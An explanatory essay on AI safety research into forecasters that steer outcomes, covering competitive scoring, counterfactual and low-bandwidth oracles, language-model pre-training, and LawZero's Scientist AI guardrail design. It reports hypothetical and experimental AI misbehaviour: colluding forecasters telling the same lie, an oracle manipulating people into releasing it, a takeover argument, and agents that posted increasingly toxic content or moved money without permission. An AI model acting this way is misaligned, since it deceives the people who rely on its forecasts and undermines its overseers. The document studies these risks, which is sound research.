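Hudson tested the method on a toy problem with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that the forecasts made look good. Hudson trained other networks to make the forecasts by minimising log loss. The training took account of how each forecast changed the decision, so the incentive to steer the decision was fully present.

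Without competition, the networks' forecasts became most accurate for the action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The process reinforced itself because the worse a network's forecast was for an action, the more the network gained by keeping the decision-maker away from that action. Networks trained with competitive scoring became more accurate about all the actions, and the decision-maker's results were significantly better.

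In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed the steering faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as that simpler training. This matches the algebra, in which the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. The findings held when Hudson switched to the Brier rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasters.

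### Shared knowledge, collusion and larger models

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose the hospital averages the forecasts of an expert and a novice who knows nothing and gives a 50% chance of death under both options. The novice's expected log loss is 0.693 either way, so it no longer cancels the difference in entropy between the options. If the expert is honest, the hospital gives extra care and the expert scores 0.193. If the expert says that 90% would die without the care and 95% with it, the averages are 70% and 72.5%, so the hospital withholds the care and the expert's score rises to 0.368.

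Hudson replies that this matters less when both forecasts come from the same model, and that slight differences between the forecasts in the experiments did not lead to dishonesty. Equally capable models might also have similar beliefs, making it hard for one to guess where it had an advantage, but Hudson does not expect this to hold for sufficiently powerful models. Hudson also doubts that any scoring rule can guarantee honesty from forecasters with private information.

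Using copies of one model raises a different problem. If both copies are lying, each should gain by switching to the truth. But if a copy expects the other to make the same choice, it expects a score of 0 whether it lies or tells the truth. The incentive therefore works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. Hudson accepts this condition and regards ensuring it as an open problem.

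Two forecasters cannot raise their combined score by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. But if both even slightly preferred that the hospital withhold care, and each could trust the other not to switch to the truth, they could bring this about by telling the same lie, without lowering their combined score. Competitive scoring removes the reward for predictability but not any other goals the forecasters may have. A forecaster that can act in the world also has an incentive to make its own forecast come true, which would lower its rival's score. Hudson replies that, by default, a predictive model's only action is to make predictions.

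The experiments do not show whether the training would work for large models, which learn mainly from records of events that their forecasts could not affect. Hudson suggests adding simulated decisions, made by simpler AI systems, to their training, but acknowledges that a model might learn to be honest only in the simulations. Hudson also expects experiments on current models to reveal little, because the theory is about systems that pursue their scores more deliberately.

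### Remedies for a single forecaster

A decision-maker can also give experts a reason to forecast honestly by choosing partly at random. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies markets that pay experts for improving the current forecast. Suppose a manager is choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, but an expert believes A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn money by correcting A's forecast only if the manager hires A, so the expert has a reason to understate B's chance.

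Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide the score by that chance. If the hospital withheld extra care from 1% of patients at random, it would multiply the score for those patients by 100. The probabilities then cancel, and the expected total is simply the sum of the scores for the two options:

0.99 × (score with care / 0.99) + 0.01 × (score without care / 0.01)

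An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.825 under the log rule, no matter how rarely the hospital withholds the care. If the forecaster instead says that 95% of patients would die with the care, the expected score falls to −2.732.

Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can give an expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option if one of the options has no chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagreed only about that option would expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule could make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report. As the chance of choosing an option approaches zero, the possible payout grows without limit. The decision-maker must also carry out whichever option is randomly chosen, which in the hospital example could mean withholding care from ten patients and causing about seven extra deaths. Chen and colleagues concede that even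 a manager hiring a developer could not credibly promise to risk hiring the slower candidate. With two or more forecasters, Hudson's method can limit the random choice to options that the decision-maker finds acceptable.

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used scoring rules of this type to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision.

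Retraining also becomes much simpler if both options stay in use. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining on enough data gives correct conditional forecasts, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. In the hospital example, the model would learn 90% and 20%, and later rounds would not change them.

The decision-maker could instead pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020). This gives the forecaster a reason to get the best option chosen, but no reason to state accurate probabilities once that option is ahead. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus, worth less than the difference in value between any two options. Suppose the manager choosing between plans A and B values success at 1, and the bonus is 0.2 times one minus the Brier loss. Honest forecasts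 lead to plan A and an expected payment of 0.65. Getting the manager to choose plan B earns at most 0.41, because the bonus cannot make up for the lower chance of success. To set these payments, the decision-maker must be able to value every outcome and know the smallest difference in value between options.

Boeken and colleagues' other proposal is to estimate the entropy from repeated cases and remove it from the score, leaving only the divergence. For the Brier rule and *n* patients who receive the same treatment, the estimate is:

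D = (observed death rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / (n − 1)

If two of ten patients die, a forecast of 20% scores −0.018 and a forecast of 30% scores −0.008, where lower is better. A forecast that matches the true probability scores zero on average, however hard the outcome is to predict. This score requires at least two similar cases for each option taken, so it does not suit a one-off decision.

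Like competition between forecasters, this removes the reward for steering towards predictable outcomes. But it gives a single forecaster no reason to prefer the honest pair of hospital forecasts to the dishonest pair that leads to extra care being withheld. Both pairs have an expected divergence of zero, and there is no rival who would gain by exposing the lie.

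## Language models trained to predict text

A forecaster gains from misleading a hospital only if its training or reasoning connects the false forecast to a better score. Language models start without that connection because they first learn from text that people wrote before training began. How much this protects against the problem depends on what each training step takes into account and on what developers do with the model afterwards.

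### The training step

Pre-training, the first stage, repeats these steps an enormous number of times:

1. The program takes a passage from a stored collection and gives the model the words up to some point.
2. The model gives a probability to every word that could come next.
3. The program looks up the word that does come next and calculates the model's surprise.
4. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, would affect the surprise. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

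Suppose the passage reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives Paris a probability of 60% and Lyon 10%. The surprise is 0.511 nats. The update pushes Paris up in proportion to the gap between 60% and 100%, and Lyon down in proportion to the gap between 10% and zero. Both gaps compare a prediction with a word that has already been written. The calculation does not include any effect the prediction might have on the person who wrote the sentence, or on anyone else.

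In the formula for public forecasts, the reward for steering was G′(p) f′(p), where f′(p) measures how much the outcome changes when the forecast changes. Stored text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so f′(p) is zero and there is no reward for steering under any scoring rule.

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) calls this kind of learning postdiction because the model guesses something that has already happened. The answer is "already locked in", like one printed at the back of a textbook, so training gives the model no incentive to manipulate it. The model still becomes good at predicting the future by learning from its wrong guesses.

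The training program supplies the real words at every point, whatever the model guessed, so the model's guesses can't change the passage to make it easier to predict. This is true even if training encourages the model to predict one word slightly worse in order to predict later ones better.

Byrnes's second argument is about how the program calculates the update. If a model happened to produce a pattern of computation that disturbed the computer's memory and overwrote the correct answer with the model's guess, training by trial and error would keep the pattern because it lowers the loss. Backpropagation follows only the algorithm's intended operations, so it is as likely to drop the pattern as to keep it. The disturbance could also corrupt the calculation of the update, but this generally wouldn't steer training towards better versions of the pattern.

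### When predictions can change the data

Neither argument fully covers a model that keeps learning while people act on its predictions. The online essay *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical model that learns to predict the video from a camera in an AI laboratory, where the staff consult its predictions. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, distrust each other. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The essay argues that a powerful model would make whichever prediction led to the future that was easier to predict.

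Its author later retracted the argument. Suppose the model gives the quarrel a 70% probability and the reconciliation 30%, and the outcomes follow its predictions. It then observes quarrels 70% of the time, as it expected, so on average its updates don't change these probabilities. Suppose also that the quarrel is harder to predict in detail, so that the details add 2 nats of loss in a quarrel and 0.5 in a reconciliation. The total average loss is then 2.16 nats, and always predicting the reconciliation would reduce it to 0.50. A forecaster that chose its predictions to minimise loss would make that switch, but a model that learns only from what it observes gets better at predicting quarrels instead. The author still expects some tilt towards futures that are simpler for the model to learn, but attributes it to a bias in the learning process rather than to optimisation.

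In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters argue the competing views about a general-purpose predictor. An intern says that several predictions could each make themselves true, so something must determine which one the machine outputs. A mathematician answers that each update only moves the machine's output towards what happened. The machine might never settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, like the hospital's retrained model, which kept alternating between 90% and 20%.

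An economist in the story compares the machine's inner workings to a prediction market, where traders earn money by improving on the current forecast. Under the log rule, a trader who moves a forecast from 95% to 99% earns 0.04 if the event happens, while one who moves it from 5% to 99% earns 2.99. If parts of a model competed this way, each would profit most by causing events that the others did not expect, which is almost the opposite of making the world predictable. Demski described this idea as speculative and does not confidently endorse any of his characters' views.

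A predictor can also drift towards self-fulfilling predictions without any incentive to do so. In an example from Byrnes, people secretly watch a model's predictions of share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Buying pushes prices up, so the model's predictions of a fall turn out wrong more often than its predictions of a rise, and it gradually stops predicting falls.

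Suppose a share has a 50% chance of rising, or 80% if people buy it, and people buy whenever the model's forecast is above 50%. Once the forecast passes 50%, training raises it to 80%, and the lowest possible loss falls from 0.693 to 0.500. Training moves the forecast towards whatever chance people's reactions produce, so it can also make the outcome less predictable. Suppose another share has a 95% chance of rising, but people sell whenever the forecast is above 50%, which cuts the chance to 60%. The forecast then settles at 60%, and the lowest possible loss increases from 0.199 to 0.673.

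Byrnes considers this probably dangerous, though he can't think of a resulting catastrophe that doesn't sound far-fetched. He suggests leaving the predictions unread, or not acting on them in ways that affect the model's data. Another option is to tell the model that people are reading its predictions. It can then learn that the price rose because people bought, instead of treating the rise as evidence that its guesses were right.

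### A mistake about causes

In 2019 Byrnes worried that a language model might choose an answer partly for its effect on the model's future training data. Suppose developers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on papers about whichever material it names. If papers on pyrite are confusing and papers on hematite are clear, the model might avoid answering "pyrite" because it assigns low probability to the confusing papers that would follow.

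Readers objected that a model with consistent probabilities would not do this. If pyrite has a 60% probability of being the better answer, the model should still give it 60% and predict that confusing papers will follow. But the answer also depends on how the program chooses its output. Suppose 1,000 papers could follow "pyrite" and only ten could follow "hematite", with the papers in each group equally likely. Each continuation that starts with "pyrite" then has a probability of 0.06%, and each that starts with "hematite" has a probability of 4%. A program that looks for the single most likely continuation will therefore choose hematite, while one that samples from the model's probabilities will choose pyrite 60% of the time.

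Byrnes accepted that avoiding pyrite would be a reasoning error, but thought that a model relying on rules of thumb might still make it, as people do. By 2021 he saw it as one of many possible errors, which a capable system would gradually learn to correct. In 2019 he had hoped for a guarantee that a pure predictor would never manipulate anyone, but two years later he was considering a predictor as one component of a larger AI system, which he expected to be dangerous by default for other reasons.

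### Asking a trained model about the future

Even if training gives no reward for steering, a model may steer when people use it for something unlike its training. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, want to use language models as pure predictors, for example of what a researcher will have written a year from now. They point out that the training text contains no cases in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome, or should have changed it but didn't, so training neither rewards nor discourages allowing for that influence. What the model does depends on how it generalises. It could imitate people in the training text who reason about the effects of forecasts.

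Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from past share prices and news, then predicts a price one year ahead. If it takes into account that its users will trade on the answer, it may look for a self-consistent forecast, such as a predicted fall that causes a sell-off and so comes true. The most accurate of these forecasts is one whose outcome is stable and hard to disturb, so even a model that optimises only for the accuracy of this one prediction would have an incentive to favour a predictable world. They note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", and consider this incentive unsafe because highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones.

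People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if the model forecast a disaster. This gives only limited protection, because the model would then favour predictable futures that look good to readers. Some bad forecasts would still come true. For example, shareholders might all prefer the share price to rise, but each one who hears that it will fall is better off selling, which pushes the price down.

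The argument assumes a model that considers the effects of its predictions and chooses ones that will turn out accurate. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible that a language model would do this, and that it would be dangerous, but they do not claim that language models generally do it, and they present no experiment. They doubt that anyone knows how to control which approach to prediction a model learns, although some designers try to rule this one out through training.

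Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to steer even though no gradient runs through its effect on the world:

1. The model searches for the prediction with the best expected score, either by design or because it has learned to search.
2. Something besides gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
3. A model trained only on historical data generalises to situations in which it can influence the outcome.
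4. Developers build powerful models by a process that doesn't rely on gradient updates.

The share-price example combines search with generalisation. Both depend on what a model has learned internally, which a developer can't tell from the training method. But the developer does know whether it used population-based training or a process without gradients. Economic competition is harder to rule out, because customers who buy the forecaster with the best live record reward steering, just as developers do when they choose among versions of a model by live accuracy.

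### The attention director argument

An older argument holds that a very good predictor would become dangerous even if it learned only from recorded human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, trace it to a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky and call it the attention director argument. In outline:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
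2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to reach an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve by first taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the model that directs its attention will realise this and do so.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the fourth step is most plausible for long-term goals, while accurately predicting the next action is a very short-term goal. Their main objection concerns the model of its own actions' effects that the attention director would need to pursue a goal. In a simple model, its choices affect only the calculation in progress, which ends when the prediction is produced. In a more complex model, its choices also affect the outside world through the computer that runs the calculation.

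Both models fit everything that has happened so far. Engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't disturb anything else, and the attention director has never seen its choices affect anything outside before the calculation ended. By Occam's razor, it should adopt the simple model. It then has no reason to look for ways to influence the outside world, so it is unlikely ever to find evidence against that model.

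Cohen and Hutter argue that even if the attention director has a model of the Earth detailed enough to predict people, and that model includes the computer the director runs on, it would contain only the choices the director actually makes. To compare its options, the director would also need rules for working out how the choices it doesn't make would affect the rest of the world, and those rules add complexity that the simple model avoids.

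This reply is fairly convincing for a model that predicts recorded behaviour, because nothing that happens after the prediction can affect its accuracy. It doesn't apply to live forecasts, because readers react after the forecast is calculated but before it can be scored, so a model that ignored their reaction would miscalculate its own accuracy. It also doesn't cover an agent that sends messages and sees the answers, since its experience already includes the outside effects of its messages. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation learners and think that some other kinds of AI are worth worrying about.

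Their conclusion is also limited to human extinction and doesn't cover smaller kinds of steering. They argue that no human has ever taken total control of humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. But people often make self-fulfilling forecasts and talk each other into things, and a perfect imitator would do so about as often.

### Training on preferences

Besides training language models to predict stored text, developers in 2026 train them on people's preferences and on success at tasks, retrain them on text that earlier models influenced, and run them as agents that see the results of their own actions. Each of these practices weakens the protection that comes from fixed data. But the reward for influencing the world in these settings is usually approval or success, which a model can gain without making the world more predictable.

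Preference training can even make a model worse at prediction. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies a language model that gives a probability for each possible result of a robot's push. At first, its estimates of the hazards were off by only 2.4 percentage points in layouts it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further with a standard method that learns from a judge's choices between pairs of answers. Although the judge was truthful, this training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situations concerned.

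The robot therefore held back from pushes that were safe. This made its decisions worse, but it isn't a case of steering towards predictability, because the model's prediction error went up. When the researchers instead trained the model on actual outcomes, or with a method that accounted for how the judge makes comparisons, the misplaced probability was at most 1.4 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that began as an accurate predictor will still be one after preference training.

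The experiments with simulated users showed that training on user feedback can produce manipulation, but they rewarded approval rather than accurate prediction. If developers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for accurately forecasting events it could affect, the model would again be rewarded for steering towards predictable outcomes.

### Retraining on text that models helped to write

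New training collections include text from earlier models. Hardt analyses a simple version in which a share λ of each new collection comes from the previous model and the rest from a stable human source. With unlimited data and perfect training, each model reproduces the mixture:

next model = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × previous model

Suppose people use a certain phrase in 2% of the places where it would fit, and the first model uses it in 10%. If λ is 0.8, so that human text makes up a fifth of each collection, the models' rate falls to 8.4% in the next model, 4.6% after five rounds and 2.9% after ten. It eventually approaches the human rate of 2%. This can happen even if the share of human text shrinks over time, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast.

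The return is far slower if developers keep all the old text and add to it. If each round adds as much text as the original collection held, and a fifth of the new text is human, the gap takes on the order of 100,000 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size, compared with 11 when new text replaces the old each round.

This process does not favour predictable text. If λ is 1, so that each model learns only from the one before, the probabilities stay the same. Real collections are finite, however, so rare phrases can disappear by chance. A phrase with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 independent samples 37% of the time, and a model that learned its probabilities from those samples alone might never produce it again. Over many rounds, this narrows the models' output, which is one form of model collapse. Narrower text is easier to predict, but the narrowing comes from sampling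 error and benefits no model. A steady supply of human text can restore the lost phrases.

If half of the human text copied the latest model's style, the models' effective share would rise from 80% to 90%, which would slow the return but not stop it. But as with the watch-time forecasts, this result depends on a stable source, which a permanent change in how people write would remove.

People also choose which outputs to publish. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training each model on its predecessors' successful outputs. They gave a small language model 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked the answers, and the next model learned only from the correct ones. After five rounds, the models solved roughly three times as many puzzles in two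 domains and five times as many in the third, averaged over three runs. Later models also found longer plans.

The paper proves that training a model on the outputs people keep is a form of reinforcement learning. Learning from an output makes the model more likely to produce it again. The REINFORCE algorithm does the same, but multiplies each change by the reward. If kept outputs have a reward of 1 and discarded outputs have a reward of 0, both methods move the weights in the same direction. Users who publish some answers and delete others therefore set a reward without knowing it, and without any developer specifying it. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward could conflict with a model's safety training.

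This leaves a gap in the fixed-data argument. Each training step treats the text as given, but whether a text is in the collection may depend on what happened after an earlier model wrote it. Suppose a model makes two kinds of forecast equally often, one that comes true 90% of the time because readers act on it and another that comes true 50% of the time. If people publish only the forecasts that came true, and each new model learns only from those, the self-fulfilling kind makes up 64% of forecasts after one round and 95% after five. Through ordinary training on stored text, the models would become better at making events predictable.

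Corrêa and colleagues did not test anything like this. Their program selected correct plans, and no plan could influence the puzzles' solutions. How people choose which text to publish is unknown, and they may well prefer surprising forecasts to accurate ones.

### Agents that see their own results

A deployed model can optimise for something even if nobody trains it further. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) studied agents that see the results of their earlier actions and try again. One agent, which ran on GPT-4, aimed to increase engagement on Twitter. It based new posts on its previous ones and on feedback about how engaging those had been. Over several rounds, its posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Telling it to avoid toxic posts did not prevent the rise in toxicity. In a repeat of the experiment with the Claude 3 models, the problem was worse in the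 larger ones.

In another case, an agent that had to pay a bill received an error message because the account held too little money, so it moved money from another account without permission. In a simulated set of software tools, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors. These models are old by 2026 standards, but the process doesn't depend on a particular model because it requires only a goal, feedback and another attempt. Since no weights change, the fixed text of pre-training and the way backpropagation works offer no protection.

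As with clicks on videos, more engagement doesn't necessarily make readers more predictable. If 5% of readers reply to a calm post and 40% reply to an angry one, selecting for engagement favours the angry post. Selecting for predictive accuracy favours the calm one, because a prediction of no reply is right for 95% of its readers. The paying agent was acting to complete a task, and nothing suggests that it tried to make anyone's behaviour more regular.

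None of these experiments found a language model steering people or events towards predictability to reduce its prediction error. But they give little evidence that models would not do so, because the researchers measured engagement, task success or the accuracy of probabilities, and none rewarded a model for forecasts that could change their own outcomes. A direct test could use the bank-run example, with simulated depositors who react to each forecast. One copy of a model would learn from the outcomes by supervised training and another by reinforcement learning on its live score, and only the second should learn to exaggerate the danger.

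## Oracles designed to have no stake in what happens

A language model that learns only from stored text cannot reduce its prediction error by changing the world. Once developers score it on events that its answers can affect, it can reduce its error by influencing those events. Several researchers have tried to design systems that have no incentive to influence events, even though people read their answers and act on them. Most of these systems are oracles, AI systems that answer questions and take no other action.

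### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and can affect the world only through its answers, but at least one possible answer would get people to release it from confinement. Release would give it the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would give that answer to any question.

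They propose a counterfactual oracle instead, which works like this:

1. A person asks about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer. Occasionally, at random, the system erases it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic program waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

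The reward is R = I × S(outcome, answer), where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. Answers can change the outcome only if people read them, and those answers always earn zero. The oracle therefore does best by stating what it expects to happen if its answer goes unread.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example has a 30% chance of a run if no forecast appears. A forecaster scored on its published forecasts would announce 97.3%, which gives an expected log score of −0.252. If the system erases that announcement, the chance of a run stays at 30% and the expected score is −2.54. A forecast of 30% would score −0.61 in that case, so the counterfactual oracle states 30%.

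This argument applies only to an oracle that pursues nothing but the reward and can't manipulate the scoring program. An oracle that picked up another aim during training could still pursue it through the answers people read.

### What the erasures cost

If the system erases 1% of answers, people lose only one answer in 100. But the oracle learns only from the erased answers, so it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke ease this problem by letting people ask several questions at once and adding up the scores. People can also start a new oracle as soon as the last one has shut down.

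However, they must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose the system erases the first oracle's forecast of a bank run, and the newspaper then publishes a second oracle's forecast of 30%, which lowers the chance of a run to 24.6%. If the first oracle anticipates this, its best answer is about 25%, because it is predicting what happens after depositors read the second forecast.

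The oracle also works only for questions whose outcomes the program can check when nobody has read the answer. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the system erases the answer, someone still has to test the treatment. Otherwise the program can't score the answer, and the oracle has no incentive to answer such questions well.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the prediction influenced investors and customers, and the company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, since every profitable company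 went on to earn 30% more than predicted. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true for the company in the example, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but this leaves no real cases of unread answers to check the oracle against. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well it models a world without its answers.

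### Answers about a world without the answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions in general. The answer is based on the assumption that nobody will read it, so anyone who reads it knows the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". For example, depositors may read that a bank run has a 30% chance, but once they have read this, the chance is 24.6%.

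Whether an oracle should predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast depends on why people ask. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true. Such a forecast suits warnings, just as a collision alarm should warn of the crash that will happen if the driver does nothing. But a depositor or investor has to live with other people's reactions to the same forecast, and so needs one that takes those reactions into account.

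Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, describes the world in which people have read its answer. It chooses from a short list of answers that the designers consider safe, and it earns its reward after people have acted on its choice. The list limits what the oracle can do, but the oracle is again rewarded for steering events through the answer it picks. If it has to name the share that will rise most, for example, it can pick one that investors will bid up because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend it for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. They also warn against splitting a long answer between two oracles, because the combined message may be dangerous even if each part is safe on its own.

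### A predictor trained to explain what people say

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that wants to escape, and they make escape worthless to it. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead aims to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop any wants. Bengio's Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI and made the case for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). "Disinterested" means the predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

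Bengio and colleagues worry that language models pick up human drives as they learn to continue human text. In their design, Scientist AI, software first sorts the training text into two kinds of record. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular person or organisation made a statement at a particular time. The Predictor has to estimate whether the statement is true as part of explaining why someone made it.

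Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. Suppose 80% of such products are safe, and companies call 95% of safe products and 90% of unsafe products safe. A model that imitates text would learn that the company has a 94% chance of calling its product safe. But the chance that the product is safe, given the company's statement, is only 81%. If an independent laboratory approves 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, its approval raises this chance to 97%.

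Figures such as the 81% are Bayesian posterior probabilities, which depend only on a prior (a set of starting probabilities) and the recorded evidence. The Predictor is trained towards the posterior for its entire dataset, which stays fixed throughout training, with a prior that favours simpler explanations. Poor data can make this posterior wrong, but no preference about the future enters into it. Nobody can calculate it exactly on this scale, and the Predictor only approximates it.

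The Scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, decides whether to release an answer. Designers first specify a harmful event. The Predictor then makes two estimates of the chance of that event, one for if the Scaffold releases the answer and one for if it withholds it. The Scaffold converts both to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

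In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75. A threshold of 0.1 on that increase would allow an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 1.1%, but little more.

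Small increases can accumulate, however. If 100 answers each added 0.09 to the log-odds of harm, the chance of harm would rise from 1% to about 99%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that all the released answers together keep the risk within an overall limit. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but withholding a storm warning, for example, would not be cautious.

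### Consequence-invariant training

The Predictor's training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desirable consequences of deploying its answers.

The rule forbids reinforcement learning on users' reactions or on later events. Developers may choose among checkpoints (saved versions of a model) only by comparing them on the fixed data, not by their error after deployment. Even a reward for preventing harm would break the rule, because it would train the Predictor to choose answers for their effects. The Scaffold makes those choices instead, using criteria people can inspect.

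LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup, and then loses on purpose. Rewarding the player for accuracy also rewards the bad play.

The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers. It learns to estimate what would happen if the Scaffold released a particular answer, but the result does not feed back into training as a reward. Once the real consequences are known, developers can add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a later training run.

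Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. Consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor the same way as its counterpart in which futures that the prior treats as interchangeable have been swapped. They prove that the posterior stays the same under these swaps.

One of its examples is a number that moves up or down by one at every step. The chance of an upward move equals the probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in this range is therefore correct, so the Predictor could steer the number to 10 by announcing 75% when the number is below 10 and 25% when it is above. But up and down are interchangeable in this example. A predictor whose rule stays the same when they are swapped can pull the number towards 10 only if it also pulls it towards −10 on the other side of zero, so there are some starting points from which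 it can't steer the number to 10.

The Predictor could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, and the paper acknowledges this limit. A number that stays near 0 is easier to predict than one that wanders. Whenever the number is away from 0, announcements of 75% and 25% also cut the average log loss at each step from 0.693 to 0.562. Symmetry therefore doesn't rule out every way of making the world predictable. The stronger protection is that training never rewards the Predictor for doing so.

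### The reply to the worry about steering

Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry that a capable system trained to minimise prediction error "might learn to influence the world it is meant to model". They agree that choosing checkpoints or answers by their later error would create pressure to influence the world, but say their design forbids such selection. The Predictor would also gain nothing by manipulating future data, because its dataset is fixed. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

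This answers the worry about selection well, provided that developers follow the rule. But it leaves open two routes to steering on Hudson's list: selection by customers and a learned search for accurate predictions. The paper addresses learned search by arguing that dangerous predictors are rare.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

In the paper, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. The main theorem is:

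probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If all the predictors that random starting weights could produce were sorted by training loss into narrow bands, R_shell would be the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the proportion of dangerous predictors within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 100%, which gives no assurance of safety.

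The proof takes only a few lines, because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average across bands. It doesn't show that either factor is small. The main claims have this status:

| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping interchangeable futures leaves the posterior unchanged | Proved within the paper's model |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, assuming that a finite C_bad exists |
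| The trained Predictor gets close to the posterior | Assumed, given enough computing power |
| The posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| R_shell is small | Argued informally, with a proof for an idealised case |
| C_bad is small | Argued informally |

According to the argument about R_shell, serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

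But the errors might be far from independent. A single misunderstanding, such as mistaking a user's growing dependence on the chatbot for recovery, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the predictors in some band shared it, R_shell would be at least 1%. These predictors would count as dangerous in the paper's terms. The paper argues that they should be rare because a systematic misreading would conflict with other evidence and raise the training loss, but it does not prove this for any real form of harm.

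According to the paper, C_bad should be small because nothing in training is directed towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they share some feature that the training algorithm responds to.

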